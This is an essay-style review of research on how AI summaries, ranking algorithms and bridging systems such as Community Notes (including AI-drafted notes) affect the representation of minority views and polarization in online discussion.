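Summaries may also change the discussion. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments on simulated, interactive platforms. AI summaries improved the quality of participants' comments without making them consistently more toxic or negative. But participants engaged less with the threads, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary.

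A study of the Chinese video platform Bilibili, where viewers post short comments that scroll across the video as it plays, found a similar convergence outside the laboratory. *The Double-Edged Sword of Time-Synchronized AI-Generated Video Summaries on In-Consumption Engagement* (Pan, Wang and Li, 2026) examined summaries matched to particular moments in a video, and tried to separate their effect from that of the video's natural high points. With the summaries, viewers posted more comments, and the comments were more alike. The researchers attribute this partly to anchoring, in which people start from the first information they receive, and partly to people saving mental effort.

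The two studies' findings on engagement conflict, plausibly because a summary can replace reading a thread but gives people watching a video something to react to. Earlier research cited by Liu and Zhang is also mixed. Summaries raised engagement with videos in one study and reduced it in another. On shopping sites, one study found that later reviews covered a narrower range of topics, while another found that their content became richer.

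A comment can resemble a summary without agreeing with it. If a summary reports that a new cycle lane will hurt local shops, a comment disputing this will probably also mention cycle lanes and shops, so software that compares meanings may rate the two as very similar. An accurate summary could also make comments more similar to it just by keeping people on the subject. These results are good evidence that summaries influence what people discuss, but weaker evidence that summaries reduce the number of positions people take.

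Liu and Zhang found no effect of AI summaries on the sentiment of later posts on Weibo. They compared 2,209 hashtags that had AI summaries with 2,728 that did not, in late 2024. Hashtags with positive summaries already had more positive posts, so comparing only later sentiment would have been misleading. They therefore measured how much sentiment changed after each hashtag's last appearance on Weibo's list of trending searches, then subtracted the change among hashtags without summaries.

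| Summary | Difference in sentiment beforehand | Estimated effect on later posts | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.46 | −0.04 | −0.12 to +0.04 |
| Negative | −1.12 | +0.01 | −0.10 to +0.13 |

On a scale from about −2 to +2, these estimates make a large average effect unlikely. But few people may have read the summaries, because users at the time had to scroll down to a folded summary and open it on a new page. If 5% of posters had read a positive summary, and it had made their posts 0.5 points more positive, the average would have risen by only 0.025 points, well within the margin of error. Weibo has since made the summaries easier to find. The study also measured average sentiment, which can stay the same while posts become more alike.

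### Omission and shared wording

A summary can narrow a discussion by leaving views out, as in the earlier example where one dissenting comment remained among eight. It can also narrow the discussion by giving every reader the same selection in the same words, even if each reader still sees as many arguments as before.

Suppose a thread of 100 comments contains 20 arguments, with five comments making each one. Someone who reads ten comments at random will see about eight of the arguments. Fifty such readers will almost certainly see all 20 between them, and can then bring them up in replies. If all 50 instead read the same summary containing eight arguments, each still sees eight, but none of them sees the other 12.

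A thread sorted by votes has much the same problem, since most readers see the same top comments. Summaries that vary between readers would do less damage. Reddit Answers often draws on different posts when asked the same question again. This frustrates anyone who wants a consistent answer, but it may help a wider range of arguments reach readers.

When many people read the same summary, the model's slant also affects them all. If they each paraphrased the discussion instead, many of their distortions would cancel out. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) describes research in which language models consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when told to preserve the meaning. The researchers found that these small shifts could add up across a network and move broader opinion.

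### Sampling by viewpoint

One remedy is to select posts so that each viewpoint keeps its share of the discussion. Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, use classifiers to label posts by sentiment, emotion and topic, and election posts also by preferred candidate. The simplest version of their method gives each label a quota proportional to its share of all the posts, then goes through the posts from most to least relevant and selects each one unless that would exceed a quota.

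If the software labelled comments by side and set a quota for each side in proportion to its share, a sample of 20 from a large thread split 70–30 would contain 14 majority comments and 6 minority ones. Random samples would average six minority comments too, but about one in nine would contain three or fewer. Quotas also avoid the bias of a system that favours comments with high scores.

Marozzo and Iannicelli tested their methods for choosing posts on Amazon reviews, Tripadvisor reviews and X posts about the 2024 US presidential election. They compared the topics in samples of 20 posts with those in the full collection, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and spurious topics. On X, their methods scored 0.58–0.63, compared with 0.45 for random samples. Summaries written from the chosen posts were also closer to a summary of the whole collection than those written from random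 samples.

Balancing positive and negative posts was not enough. The researchers checked this with the most thorough version of their method, which has no quotas and reassesses every remaining post before each pick. When it balanced sentiment alone, the average topic score across the three collections was 0.56, about the same as for random samples (0.57). Balancing topics as well raised it to 0.66. This makes sense because two people can oppose a policy equally strongly for unrelated reasons, and a sample balanced by sentiment may include only one of those reasons.

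The comparison has some weaknesses. The methods tended to choose longer posts, so on X the model had about a third more text than with random samples. The test of the finished summaries compared them with a summary of the full collection. DeliberationBank showed that models can represent unusual opinions less well even when they read everything, and a sampled summary with the same fault would still score highly. The tests also did not measure how much of each summary was about the minority.

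Quotas can also exclude very small groups. A view held by 2% of commenters gets 0.4 of a place in a sample of 20, which the simplest version rounds down to zero. A random sample would include at least one such comment about a third of the time. Guaranteeing every identified view one place would fix this, but 20 views with 2% support each would then fill the whole sample.

### Combining opinions before writing

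*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes software that weighs opinions mathematically instead of leaving this to the language model that writes the summary. The software breaks each film review into judgements on matters such as plot, performances and pacing. It then combines the judgements into a verdict on each matter, choosing the set of verdicts that conflicts least with the reviews. Finally, a language model turns the verdicts into sentences and the sentences into a paragraph.

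The researchers compared this with a method in which the language model combines the reviews as it writes the summary. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on several criteria, including how clearly they presented disagreement.

| Model writing the summary | Combines reviews while writing | Receives combined verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Llama 8B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
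| Qwen 4B | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | 5.1 |

The procedure greatly improved the results of the two models that did badly without it, hardly changed those of the next two and made GPT-5's worse. A capable model may do better with the reviews themselves, which contain reasons and qualifications that a verdict on "pacing" leaves out. The method could still suit a platform that uses a small, cheap model to summarise millions of threads.

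Whether minority views survive depends heavily on how the procedure measures conflict. Suppose 70 reviewers praise a film's pacing and 30 criticise it. If the software minimises the total number of conflicts, it will choose praise and omit the criticism, because praise contradicts 30 people instead of 70. If it minimises the worst conflict with any single reviewer, praise and criticism tie, and averaging them produces an even split. Neither result preserves the 70–30 balance. The general method allows either rule, so combining opinions in advance does not by itself protect minorities.

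Film reviews are also easier to summarise than political arguments in one respect, because critics tend to judge the same few things. In an argument about immigration, people may disagree about which issues matter, and a fixed list of issues could exclude someone's main point before the software combines any opinions.

### Covering more of a thread

Selecting individual comments can separate a claim from the replies that challenge it. *ThreadSumm* (Olabisi, Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) presents a system designed to cover the whole thread when summarising nested discussions. A language model lists the people, things and places that members discuss, then breaks the thread into short statements that each contain one piece of information. It arranges the statements in a logical order and writes several versions of a summary. The model scores each version for coverage and coherence, keeps the ordering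 used in the best one and repeats the process.

To test whether this preserved a range of opinions, the researchers sorted the sentences in each thread into five clusters by meaning. They counted a cluster as covered if at least one summary sentence was close enough to a sentence in that cluster. The table gives the average share of clusters covered for 250 Reddit threads and 117 from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

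| Model | Reddit, ordinary prompt | Reddit, ThreadSumm | Stack Overflow, ordinary prompt | Stack Overflow, ThreadSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

Human raters also preferred ThreadSumm's coverage, giving it 4.9 out of 5, against 3.4 for the ordinary prompt. Length probably explains part of the improvement, since ThreadSumm's summaries averaged 169 words and the ordinary ones 107. When the researchers limited all summaries to five sentences, ThreadSumm still did better on two of their three general quality measures, but they did not repeat the test of opinion clusters. The models are several generations old, so newer ones may need less help.

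A cluster of similar sentences may contain details people mentioned rather than an opinion. In one of the paper's examples, Reddit users discuss how much to pay for a low-mileage 1988 Mazda. ThreadSumm's summary gives more details than a shorter one by another method, including the original asking price, the lower current price and the price of similar cars in Australia. But it omits the thread's main judgement, that the car is still too expensive, which the shorter summary includes.

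ThreadSumm also does not use information about who replied to whom, because it is often unavailable. Its summaries may therefore include both a claim and its rebuttal without making clear that one answers the other. Reddit records who replied to whom and could keep the two together, which would directly address the loss of replies in Reddit Answers.

### Links to the original comments

A link from each claim to the original comment lets readers check who made the claim, whether anyone challenged it and whether the summary represents it fairly. Links can also restore some of the variety lost when everyone reads the same summary, since readers who follow different links will see different parts of the discussion. If the summary reduces a minority's argument to half a sentence, readers can still find the full argument through the link.

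Most readers may never follow the links in a summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that people click on search results less often when an AI summary appears. The study covered web search, and people who come to Reddit for the discussion may be more likely to follow links. Even so, a platform should not rely on links to correct a summary that gives a false impression on first reading. Links are more useful for checking summaries. Moderators or software could use them to compare each claim with its source before publication, and dissenters could use them to point to comments that the summary misrepresents.

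Links to sources only help readers check what a summary includes. If the summary leaves out a view, there is no claim to link, and a reader who checks every source will find nothing wrong.

### The Habermas Machine

Unlike the methods described so far, the Habermas Machine gives the people whose views it summarises a chance to object. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes this Google DeepMind system, which is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and designed to help small groups agree on a statement about a social or political issue.

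Participants first write down their opinions. One language model drafts several possible group statements, and a second predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each draft. The system then uses a voting rule to combine the resulting rankings and pick a statement, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) explains. Participants write critiques, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

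The voting rule alone may not protect a minority. Suppose a group of five is choosing between a statement that everyone finds acceptable and one that three members prefer but the other two strongly oppose. A majority-preference rule would pick the second, because rankings don't record how strongly people object. Protecting the minority therefore also depends heavily on the drafts and critiques.

In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI mediator's statements to those written by human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at 56% of cases according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The AI statements presented the majority position better than the human ones, but did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority position.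 Groups disagreed less after discussion through the AI mediator, but not after discussion without a mediator.

The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that after the critiques, the statements gave minorities more weight than that. This is probably because people who feel neglected by a draft have more to correct. If so, inviting objections compensates for what a summariser misses, though it could also give extra weight to whoever complains most.

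Critics object to the goal more than to the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that choosing what to optimise and how to combine opinions builds in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. These are fair criticisms of using the system to summarise a community. A statement may be acceptable to everyone because it leaves out what they disagree about, and readers would then learn less about the dispute than from a list of competing positions.

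The reduction in disagreement is also ambiguous, because participants may have heard good arguments or may have gone along with a statement that appeared to represent the group. Govers and colleagues treat movement towards the majority as a risk of AI summaries, whereas Tessler and colleagues count convergence on a shared view as a success.

Using the Habermas Machine on Reddit would also raise practical problems. Participants have to write an opinion, read a draft and return with a critique, but most people who read a thread never comment. The system gives participants no information about the issue, so it cannot correct a mistake that the whole group shares. *Habermolt* (2026) describes alternatives that do not seek a single statement. Pol.is, a discussion tool, groups people by how they vote on statements and maps where they disagree. Other methods choose several statements that together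 represent a population's opinions proportionally.

### Proportions or equal space

If a summary gives one paragraph to each side of a 90–10 dispute, readers may assume opinion is evenly divided. Giving the figures would correct that impression, but results from Govers and colleagues suggest it would also draw readers towards the majority. Both formats can include every argument, but they differ in what they convey about each side's popularity.

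A system can count opinions without showing readers the result. Aghaebe and colleagues cite a technique in which the model works out how common each opinion is before writing the summary. This improved larger models' coverage of minority opinions but was less reliable with smaller models. A platform could use such counts to make sure a summary includes a view held by 10% of commenters, but describe the view as less common instead of giving the percentage. Readers would know the balance of opinion less precisely, but might feel less pressure to conform.

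Any percentage also needs a clear description of whom it covers. In the 70–30 community, if half of the minority stops commenting, the remaining comments split 82–18, even though nobody has changed their mind. The label "82% support the proposal" would then be wrong about the community. "82% of comments support the proposal" would be correct but easy to misread. If people then conform to the figure or keep quiet because of it, the next summary will show an even larger majority.

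How much the numbers should count also depends on the question. If 90 of 100 people who have installed a particular boiler report that it leaks, that proportion is useful evidence, and a summary that hid it by giving both sides equal space would serve buyers badly. If 90 of 100 people prefer one design for a town square, readers learn which design is popular, but that gives them no reason to like it. For questions of taste or values, it may be better to put the figures after each side's reasons, so that readers consider the arguments before they learn which side is larger. Readers in the experiment by Govers and colleagues apparently saw the percentages before the comments, so the experiment does not show whether changing the order would reduce conformity.

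## Adding opposing and minority views to a ranking

A ranked list has to give a minority view a whole place to include it, whereas a summary can mention it in half a sentence. In the 70–30 community, where members vote strictly by side, the majority takes all ten visible places. Software can include more views by penalising comments that resemble those already chosen, or by guaranteeing every sizeable group of voters some representation.

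### Penalising similarity

Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed the best-known penalty, maximal marginal relevance, in 1998 for search results and summaries. The software gives first place to the most relevant item. For each later place, it scores all the remaining items and takes the highest:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against variety.

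Suppose a thread about a new cycle lane has three comments. Comment A, which predicts that the lane will hurt local shops, has a relevance of 0.90. Comment B makes the same point in other words, with a relevance of 0.85 and a similarity to A of 0.95. Comment C, about children cycling to school, has a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity to A of 0.20. A takes first place. With λ at 0.7, the scores for second place are

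B: (0.7 × 0.85) − (0.3 × 0.95) = 0.31

C: (0.7 × 0.60) − (0.3 × 0.20) = 0.36

C therefore comes second, although it is much less relevant. If λ were above 0.75, B would come second.

The result depends on what the software counts as similar. If it compares topics or wording, it may rank a rebuttal of A lower, as if it repeated A. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares votes instead of text. It defines the distance between two comments as the share of users who approve of one but not the other. By this measure, any two majority comments in the 70–30 community are identical, while a majority comment and a minority one are as far apart as possible.

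Even with that measure, the penalty would add only one minority comment. Suppose relevance is the share of members who approve, 0.7 for a majority comment and 0.3 for a minority one, and λ stays at 0.7. Once a majority comment is in first place, another majority comment scores 0.19 and a minority comment scores 0.21, so the minority comment takes second place. Every remaining comment then has an exact match on the list and receives the same penalty, so majority comments fill the other eight places. Lowering λ would not add more minority comments, and raising it above about 0.71 would leave none on the list.

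### Guaranteeing representation

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) borrows a standard called justified representation from the theory of committee elections. If n users have voted on comments and the list has k places, a group of n/k users is large enough to have a proportional claim to one place. The standard requires that whenever all members of a group at least that large approve of the same comment, at least one of them approves of something on the list.

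With 100 voters and ten places, n/k is 10. All 30 minority members approve of the same comments, but a list of ten majority comments contains nothing that any of them approves of, so it fails. Replacing one majority comment with a minority one fixes the list.

The guarantee is weak. A united minority of 49 would be guaranteed only that one place, and a group of nine would be guaranteed none. The 30 members would also be guaranteed nothing if they were split into five groups of six and no comment appealed to more than one group, because each group would be too small.

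Finding the best list that meets the standard can take too much computation on a large platform, so Revel and colleagues use a shortcut. The software considers only the users who do not yet approve of anything on the list, and finds the comment that the largest number of them approve of. If that number is at least n/k, it adds the comment and repeats the search. When no comment qualifies, it fills the remaining places using the platform's usual score. In the 70–30 community, it would add one comment from each side and then, if the usual score is popularity, eight more from the majority.

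Outsiders could also use the standard to test an existing list. For each comment left out, they would count the users who approve of it but of nothing on the list, then divide the largest count by n/k. A list fails if the result is 1 or more, and the all-majority top ten scores 30/10, or 3. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) extended this test to the questions that members of the public put to expert panels during organised deliberations. Software generally produced more representative sets of questions than human moderators had, whether it selected participants' own questions or wrote new ones. The comparison somewhat favours the software, because the selection method optimised the same measure the researchers used to judge it. The researchers also had to infer what each participant wanted from how closely each question resembled the one that participant had proposed.

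### What representation costs

In the 70–30 community, ten majority comments have 700 approvals in total. A list with nine majority comments and one minority comment has 660, or 6% fewer. A proportional list, with seven majority comments and three minority comments, has 580, or 17% fewer.

Revel and colleagues tested the guarantee on comments about campus protests from Remesh, a service where participants write opinions and vote on other people's. Two sessions of about 300 Americans covered ten questions, and the software picked eight comments for each. The researchers ranked the comments separately by popularity, by approval across left, centre and right (a form of bridging), and by a text classifier's scores for qualities such as reasoning, respect and curiosity. The table shows the average share of people who approved of none of the eight comments, and how much of its score each ranking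 lost when the researchers added the guarantee.

| Ranking | No approved comment, without guarantee | No approved comment, with guarantee | Score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 18% | 5% | about 5% |
| Approval across political groups | 15% | 4% | about 6% |
| Quality classifier | 4% | 2% | about 15% |

The largest loss is misleading, because the quality classifier's lists already met the standard on all ten questions and the guarantee required no changes to them. The loss came from the shortcut, which picks its first comments for breadth of support and ignores their quality. A platform could avoid it by testing each list first and changing only those that fail. Ranking by popularity met the standard on three of the ten questions, and ranking by approval across political groups met it on five.

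In theory, meeting the standard could lower a list's score for approval across groups by much more. If users' tastes follow no pattern, a ten-place list that meets the standard may keep only a tenth of that score. But if users fall into two camps, each with a comment that everyone in it likes, meeting the standard takes at most two places. The other eight can go to the highest-scoring comments, so the list keeps at least 80% of the best possible score. On Remesh, one or two comments were always enough to meet the standard.

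Participants had voted on only a few comments each, and Remesh predicted the rest of their votes, so "approved" in the table often means a predicted approval. Revel and colleagues suggest that these predictions may favour longer comments, which the quality classifier also tends to score highly, and this might explain the classifier's surprisingly good results. The researchers reranked old comments, so nobody read or reacted to the new lists.

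Hafid and colleagues object that if two comments satisfy the guarantee, it doesn't constrain the other six. They favour a balanced version, in which each comment on the list must represent the same number of users. In the 70–30 community, each of the ten comments would represent ten people, so seven would have to represent the majority and three the minority.

They tested several methods on Remesh comments about protests. On divisive questions, popularity ranking was no better than random selection at including something for everyone, and was sometimes worse. When the list had only two or three places, a balanced method that also avoided near-duplicates usually left out the fewest people. Its advantage was less consistent on longer lists, where maximising variety alone could do better than either form of the guarantee. The data come from the same collection that Revel and colleagues used,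 so the results add little independent evidence that the approach would work elsewhere. A check on British data gave similar results, but its groups had only five people each.

None of these guarantees specifies the order of the list, so the only minority comment could be in tenth place, where fewer people will read it. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes proportional rankings, which are designed to give each group its share of the top places wherever the reader stops. A united group making up 30% of users would get about three of the first ten places and six of the first twenty.

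### Two experiments with opposing views

A ranking can ensure that a view appears, but readers may react badly to it. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) surveyed 1,652 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts.

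Republicans who received the offer became more conservative on policy issues, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale (0.11 standard deviations), compared with Republicans who did not. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but by too little to distinguish from chance. The study's estimate for the most attentive Republicans is much larger, at 0.60 points, but it is based on 53 people and calculated as if only they had moved. It is too high if less attentive participants also moved.

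Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, found a more encouraging response on Facebook. Levy surveyed 37,494 Americans in early 2018, then offered a random two-thirds of them up to four news outlets to follow, either liberal ones such as MSNBC or conservative ones such as Fox News. About half of those who received an offer followed at least one outlet, though Levy did not pay them to. Offering people opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79% over two weeks, from a low base of 1.7 visits.

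About two months later, people Levy had offered opposing outlets were less hostile towards the other party than those he had offered like-minded ones. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations overall and 0.06 among those who accepted. For those who accepted, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about one degree on a 100-degree scale. Their opinions on political issues did not measurably change.

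Levy suggests that participants came to understand the other side's arguments without finding them persuasive. This explanation fits the hostility measure, where the largest change was in how difficult people found it to see things from each party's point of view. Participants did not become noticeably better informed about current events or come to see the other party as less extreme.

Facebook's feed reduced how much opposing news the experiment delivered. Over two weeks, offering people like-minded outlets to follow added 64 posts from those outlets to the average participant's feed, while offering opposing outlets added only 31. The biggest cause of this gap was Facebook's ranking. *The Facebook filter bubble* (2021), a summary from the American Economic Association, reports that a liberal who followed Fox News saw fewer of its posts than a liberal who followed MSNBC saw of MSNBC's. People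 also followed fewer of the opposing outlets, and there was weak evidence that they used Facebook less after being offered them.

This looks like a filter bubble, whereas Bakshy and colleagues found that ranking had only a small effect on cross-cutting news. The difference may come from how people came to follow the outlets. Levy's participants followed outlets they might never have chosen unprompted, and Facebook had little evidence that they would click. In his control group, the posts people saw were no more one-sided than the outlets they followed. People who follow an opposing outlet of their own accord are probably interested in it, which would make the software less likely to hide its posts.

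### Speakers, choice and tone

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Bail and colleagues measured policy opinions, while Levy's encouraging result concerns hostility. On opinions, Bail and colleagues found a small shift among Republicans, and Levy found no measurable shift. Levy also checked whether participants moved away from the outlets he offered them and found no evidence that they did.

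The speakers may explain some of the difference. Many of the accounts on Bail and colleagues' list belonged to politicians and commentators, who are more polarised than ordinary voters. Levy argues that opposing opinion leaders are likely to upset people more than opposing news outlets do. Bail and colleagues also could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more politics in general, to elites, or to more posts by women and members of ethnic minorities.

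Participants also had different amounts of choice. People who dislike MSNBC could decline Levy's offer or scroll past its posts, whereas Bail and colleagues paid people to keep reading and asked them to turn off Twitter's ranking so that they would see the posts. The Twitter experiment also supplied 24 posts a day, compared with an average of about two in the Facebook experiment. Levy's experiment is the better guide to what happens when a platform suggests an opposing source. Bail and colleagues' result is more relevant when a platform inserts opposing posts into everyone's feed, because the posts also reach people who would have declined them, though nobody would be paying those users to read them.

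Larger and later experiments that changed feeds in other ways found little evidence of either a strong backlash or a strong benefit. Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook experiment could have detected an effect on hostility as small as the one Levy found, but it found none. However, it added few opposing political posts, and these did not necessarily come from news outlets. Democrats' opinions also barely changed when X's ranking showed them more conservative posts.

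Tone is a plausible explanation, but neither Bail and colleagues nor Levy varied it separately from the speaker. According to an expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while reducing hostility has a measurable effect. If that is right, a platform that adds opposing posts should consider their tone at least as carefully as their number.

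### Objections to more variety

Making people less hostile is only one reason to add opposing and minority views to a ranking. Members of a minority may want others to hear them, and readers may want to know the best case against their own view even if it doesn't persuade them. But there are good reasons for caution.

Variety does not guarantee quality. Suppose ten of the 100 voters in a health forum all approve of a false claim about vaccines and of nothing on a ten-place list. Justified representation then requires the list to include something that at least one of the ten approves of, which might be a careful comment about known side effects rather than the false claim. Revel and colleagues' approach allows a platform to choose the highest-quality list that meets this standard, although their shortcut does not always find it.

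If the group approves only of false claims, the platform has to choose between accuracy and representation. For a factual question, I expect few people would defend a rule that gives a claim prominence because a tenth of voters like it. But a filter meant to raise quality can also remove the views that a wider list should include. Revel and colleagues cite research in which civility classifiers disproportionately flagged comments about experiences of racism.

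A quota for each political side requires someone to decide which sides count and a way to label every comment. Justified representation needs neither because it defines groups by their votes, so the groups in a thread about a city budget can differ from those in a thread about basketball. On Remesh, the guarantee generally improved representation for people on the left, centre and right without using their political labels.

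The platform still decides how long the list is, whose votes to include and whether an upvote means agreement. Cutting the list from ten places to four raises the share of voters a group needs to claim a place from 10% to 25%. On a ten-place list, ten fake accounts among 100 voters could claim a place for their own comment, so the guarantee gives people a new reason to manipulate votes.

Publishing the rule would let outsiders check some of these decisions. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that this is a large improvement but not enough, because the operator still controls which endorsements are in the database and can quietly stop showing certain items. It proposes that participants keep their own copies of the data and run the rule themselves. That might suit an organised consultation, but most Reddit users seem unlikely to do it.

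Support communities raise a different problem because their members, such as recovering gamblers or followers of a persecuted religion, may be there to get away from people who disapprove of them. If hostile visitors make up a tenth of the voters and all upvote the same attack, a ten-place list may have to include something they upvoted.

The simplest reply is to count only members' votes. The guarantee would then protect disagreements within the community, such as whether recovering gamblers should avoid all betting or can safely buy a lottery ticket, without including people who reject its purpose. Members can still find opposing views elsewhere. But r/The_Donald could have used the same rule to exclude its critics, since its moderators decided who could take part. A platform could reasonably let a support group set its own boundaries while expecting more openness from a community that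 presents itself as a general forum for politics or local news.

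## Ranking for agreement across groups and for less hostility

A ranking that guarantees representation can list a comment that one group loves and everyone else hates. Bridging instead ranks content higher when people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The best-documented example is Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note under the post only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful.

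### How Community Notes scores a note

At first, Twitter approved a note if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful, whoever they were. In February 2022 it switched to the model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe in *Birdwatch*:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The overall mean, μ, accounts for how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, and the user intercept, iᵤ, accounts for how lenient this rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software infers the scale from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics.

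The note intercept, iₙ, is the appeal that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.40 and marks it unhelpful if its intercept is −0.08 or below. Notes in between need more ratings.

The software finds the values that best fit the ratings, subject to a penalty for large values. The penalty on the intercepts is five times that on the factors (0.15 versus 0.03), so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible.

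Suppose raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.3. Ten people rate each of two notes:

- Note A has eight raters from the first camp, who all call it helpful, and two from the second, who both call it unhelpful.
- Note B has five raters from each camp, and four in each call it helpful.

Both notes have an average rating of 0.8. Without the penalties, the model fits note A perfectly with a note factor of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second. Ratings of note B don't depend on viewpoint, so its intercept is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The penalties reduce the intercepts to about 0.17 for note A and 0.43 for note B, and X would display only note B.

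The intercept is roughly how helpful someone midway between the camps would find the note, compared with the average note. Note A has a high average rating only because most of its raters came from one camp. If ten people from that camp had all called it helpful and nobody else had rated it, its intercept would still be only 0.11, because the unequal penalties make the model assign five-sixths of the note's appeal to viewpoint.

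On these assumptions, in the 70–30 community where everyone votes by side, a majority comment would score about 0.18 and a minority comment about 0.16. Bridging would remove nearly all of the majority's advantage, but it would not reserve a place for the minority. A comment that both sides liked would rank above either.

### How well the notes work

Wojcik and colleagues tested notes in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The researchers used this survey to pick the model, so the 41% figure may be too high. A later survey with a lower threshold for including notes found a reduction of 26%. When Twitter randomly withheld notes from some users, those who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like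 or retweet the post.

Most notes never appear. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that of the 1.85 million notes contributors had written by January 2025, X was displaying 7.9%, 4.0% had been rated unhelpful, and 88.1% had no verdict. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024, and warned that note writers might give up.

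Notes also tend to arrive late. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites an average delay of 26 hours after the post, while half of a post's reposts typically occur within about six hours. If reposting keeps halving every six hours, only about 5% of reposts remain after 26 hours. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. A reduction of that size would prevent about 2% of the post's total reposts if the note came after 26 hours, and 23% if it came after six.

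This may explain why notes seem to work on individual posts but not always across the platform. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no measurable reduction in engagement with misleading posts and suggested delay as a likely reason. However, a few very slow notes can raise the average delay considerably. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that between September 2025 and March 2026, notes that got a verdict typically got it about six hours after they were written.

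The switch to bridging may also have changed how contributors treat each other. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes from before and after February 2022. Afterwards, contributors disagreed more often (the negative share of their interactions rose from 32% to 39%) but split less cleanly into two opposing groups (an index of this split fell from 0.74 to 0.65). Twitter told contributors about the new rule in a banner, so it could plausibly have affected their behaviour, but the pool of contributors was also growing, and the study could not separate the two effects.

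Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems, and Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States. Meta's *Community Notes* has the same basic requirement as X's, that people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful.

### Notes drafted by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI software propose notes, though human ratings still determine which ones appear. In the early months, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes visible each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception.

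The largest AI note writer comes from X's Community Notes team, which includes Miller and colleagues. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. The number of notes X displays each day, from both people and AI, rose 86% in the year to September 2026. Much of the increase seems to be extra coverage, since humans proposed no note for 42% of the posts that had one displayed.

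The R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. The gap was wider for political notes, at 15.8% compared with 5.7%. Raters praised the AI-written notes for their directness, sources and neutral tone. Their most common criticism was that the notes were unnecessary.

Selection also helps the AI notes succeed. X's AI writer predicts which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, discards drafts that seem unlikely to pass and deletes notes that get poor early ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but it could also steer the AI away from the most divisive posts, where agreement is hardest to reach. Of the posts with a displayed note, 30% still have notes written only by people. X is also trying collaborative notes, in which an AI note goes through several versions as people comment on it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community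 Notes* (2026) studies these notes.

### Posts and public consultations

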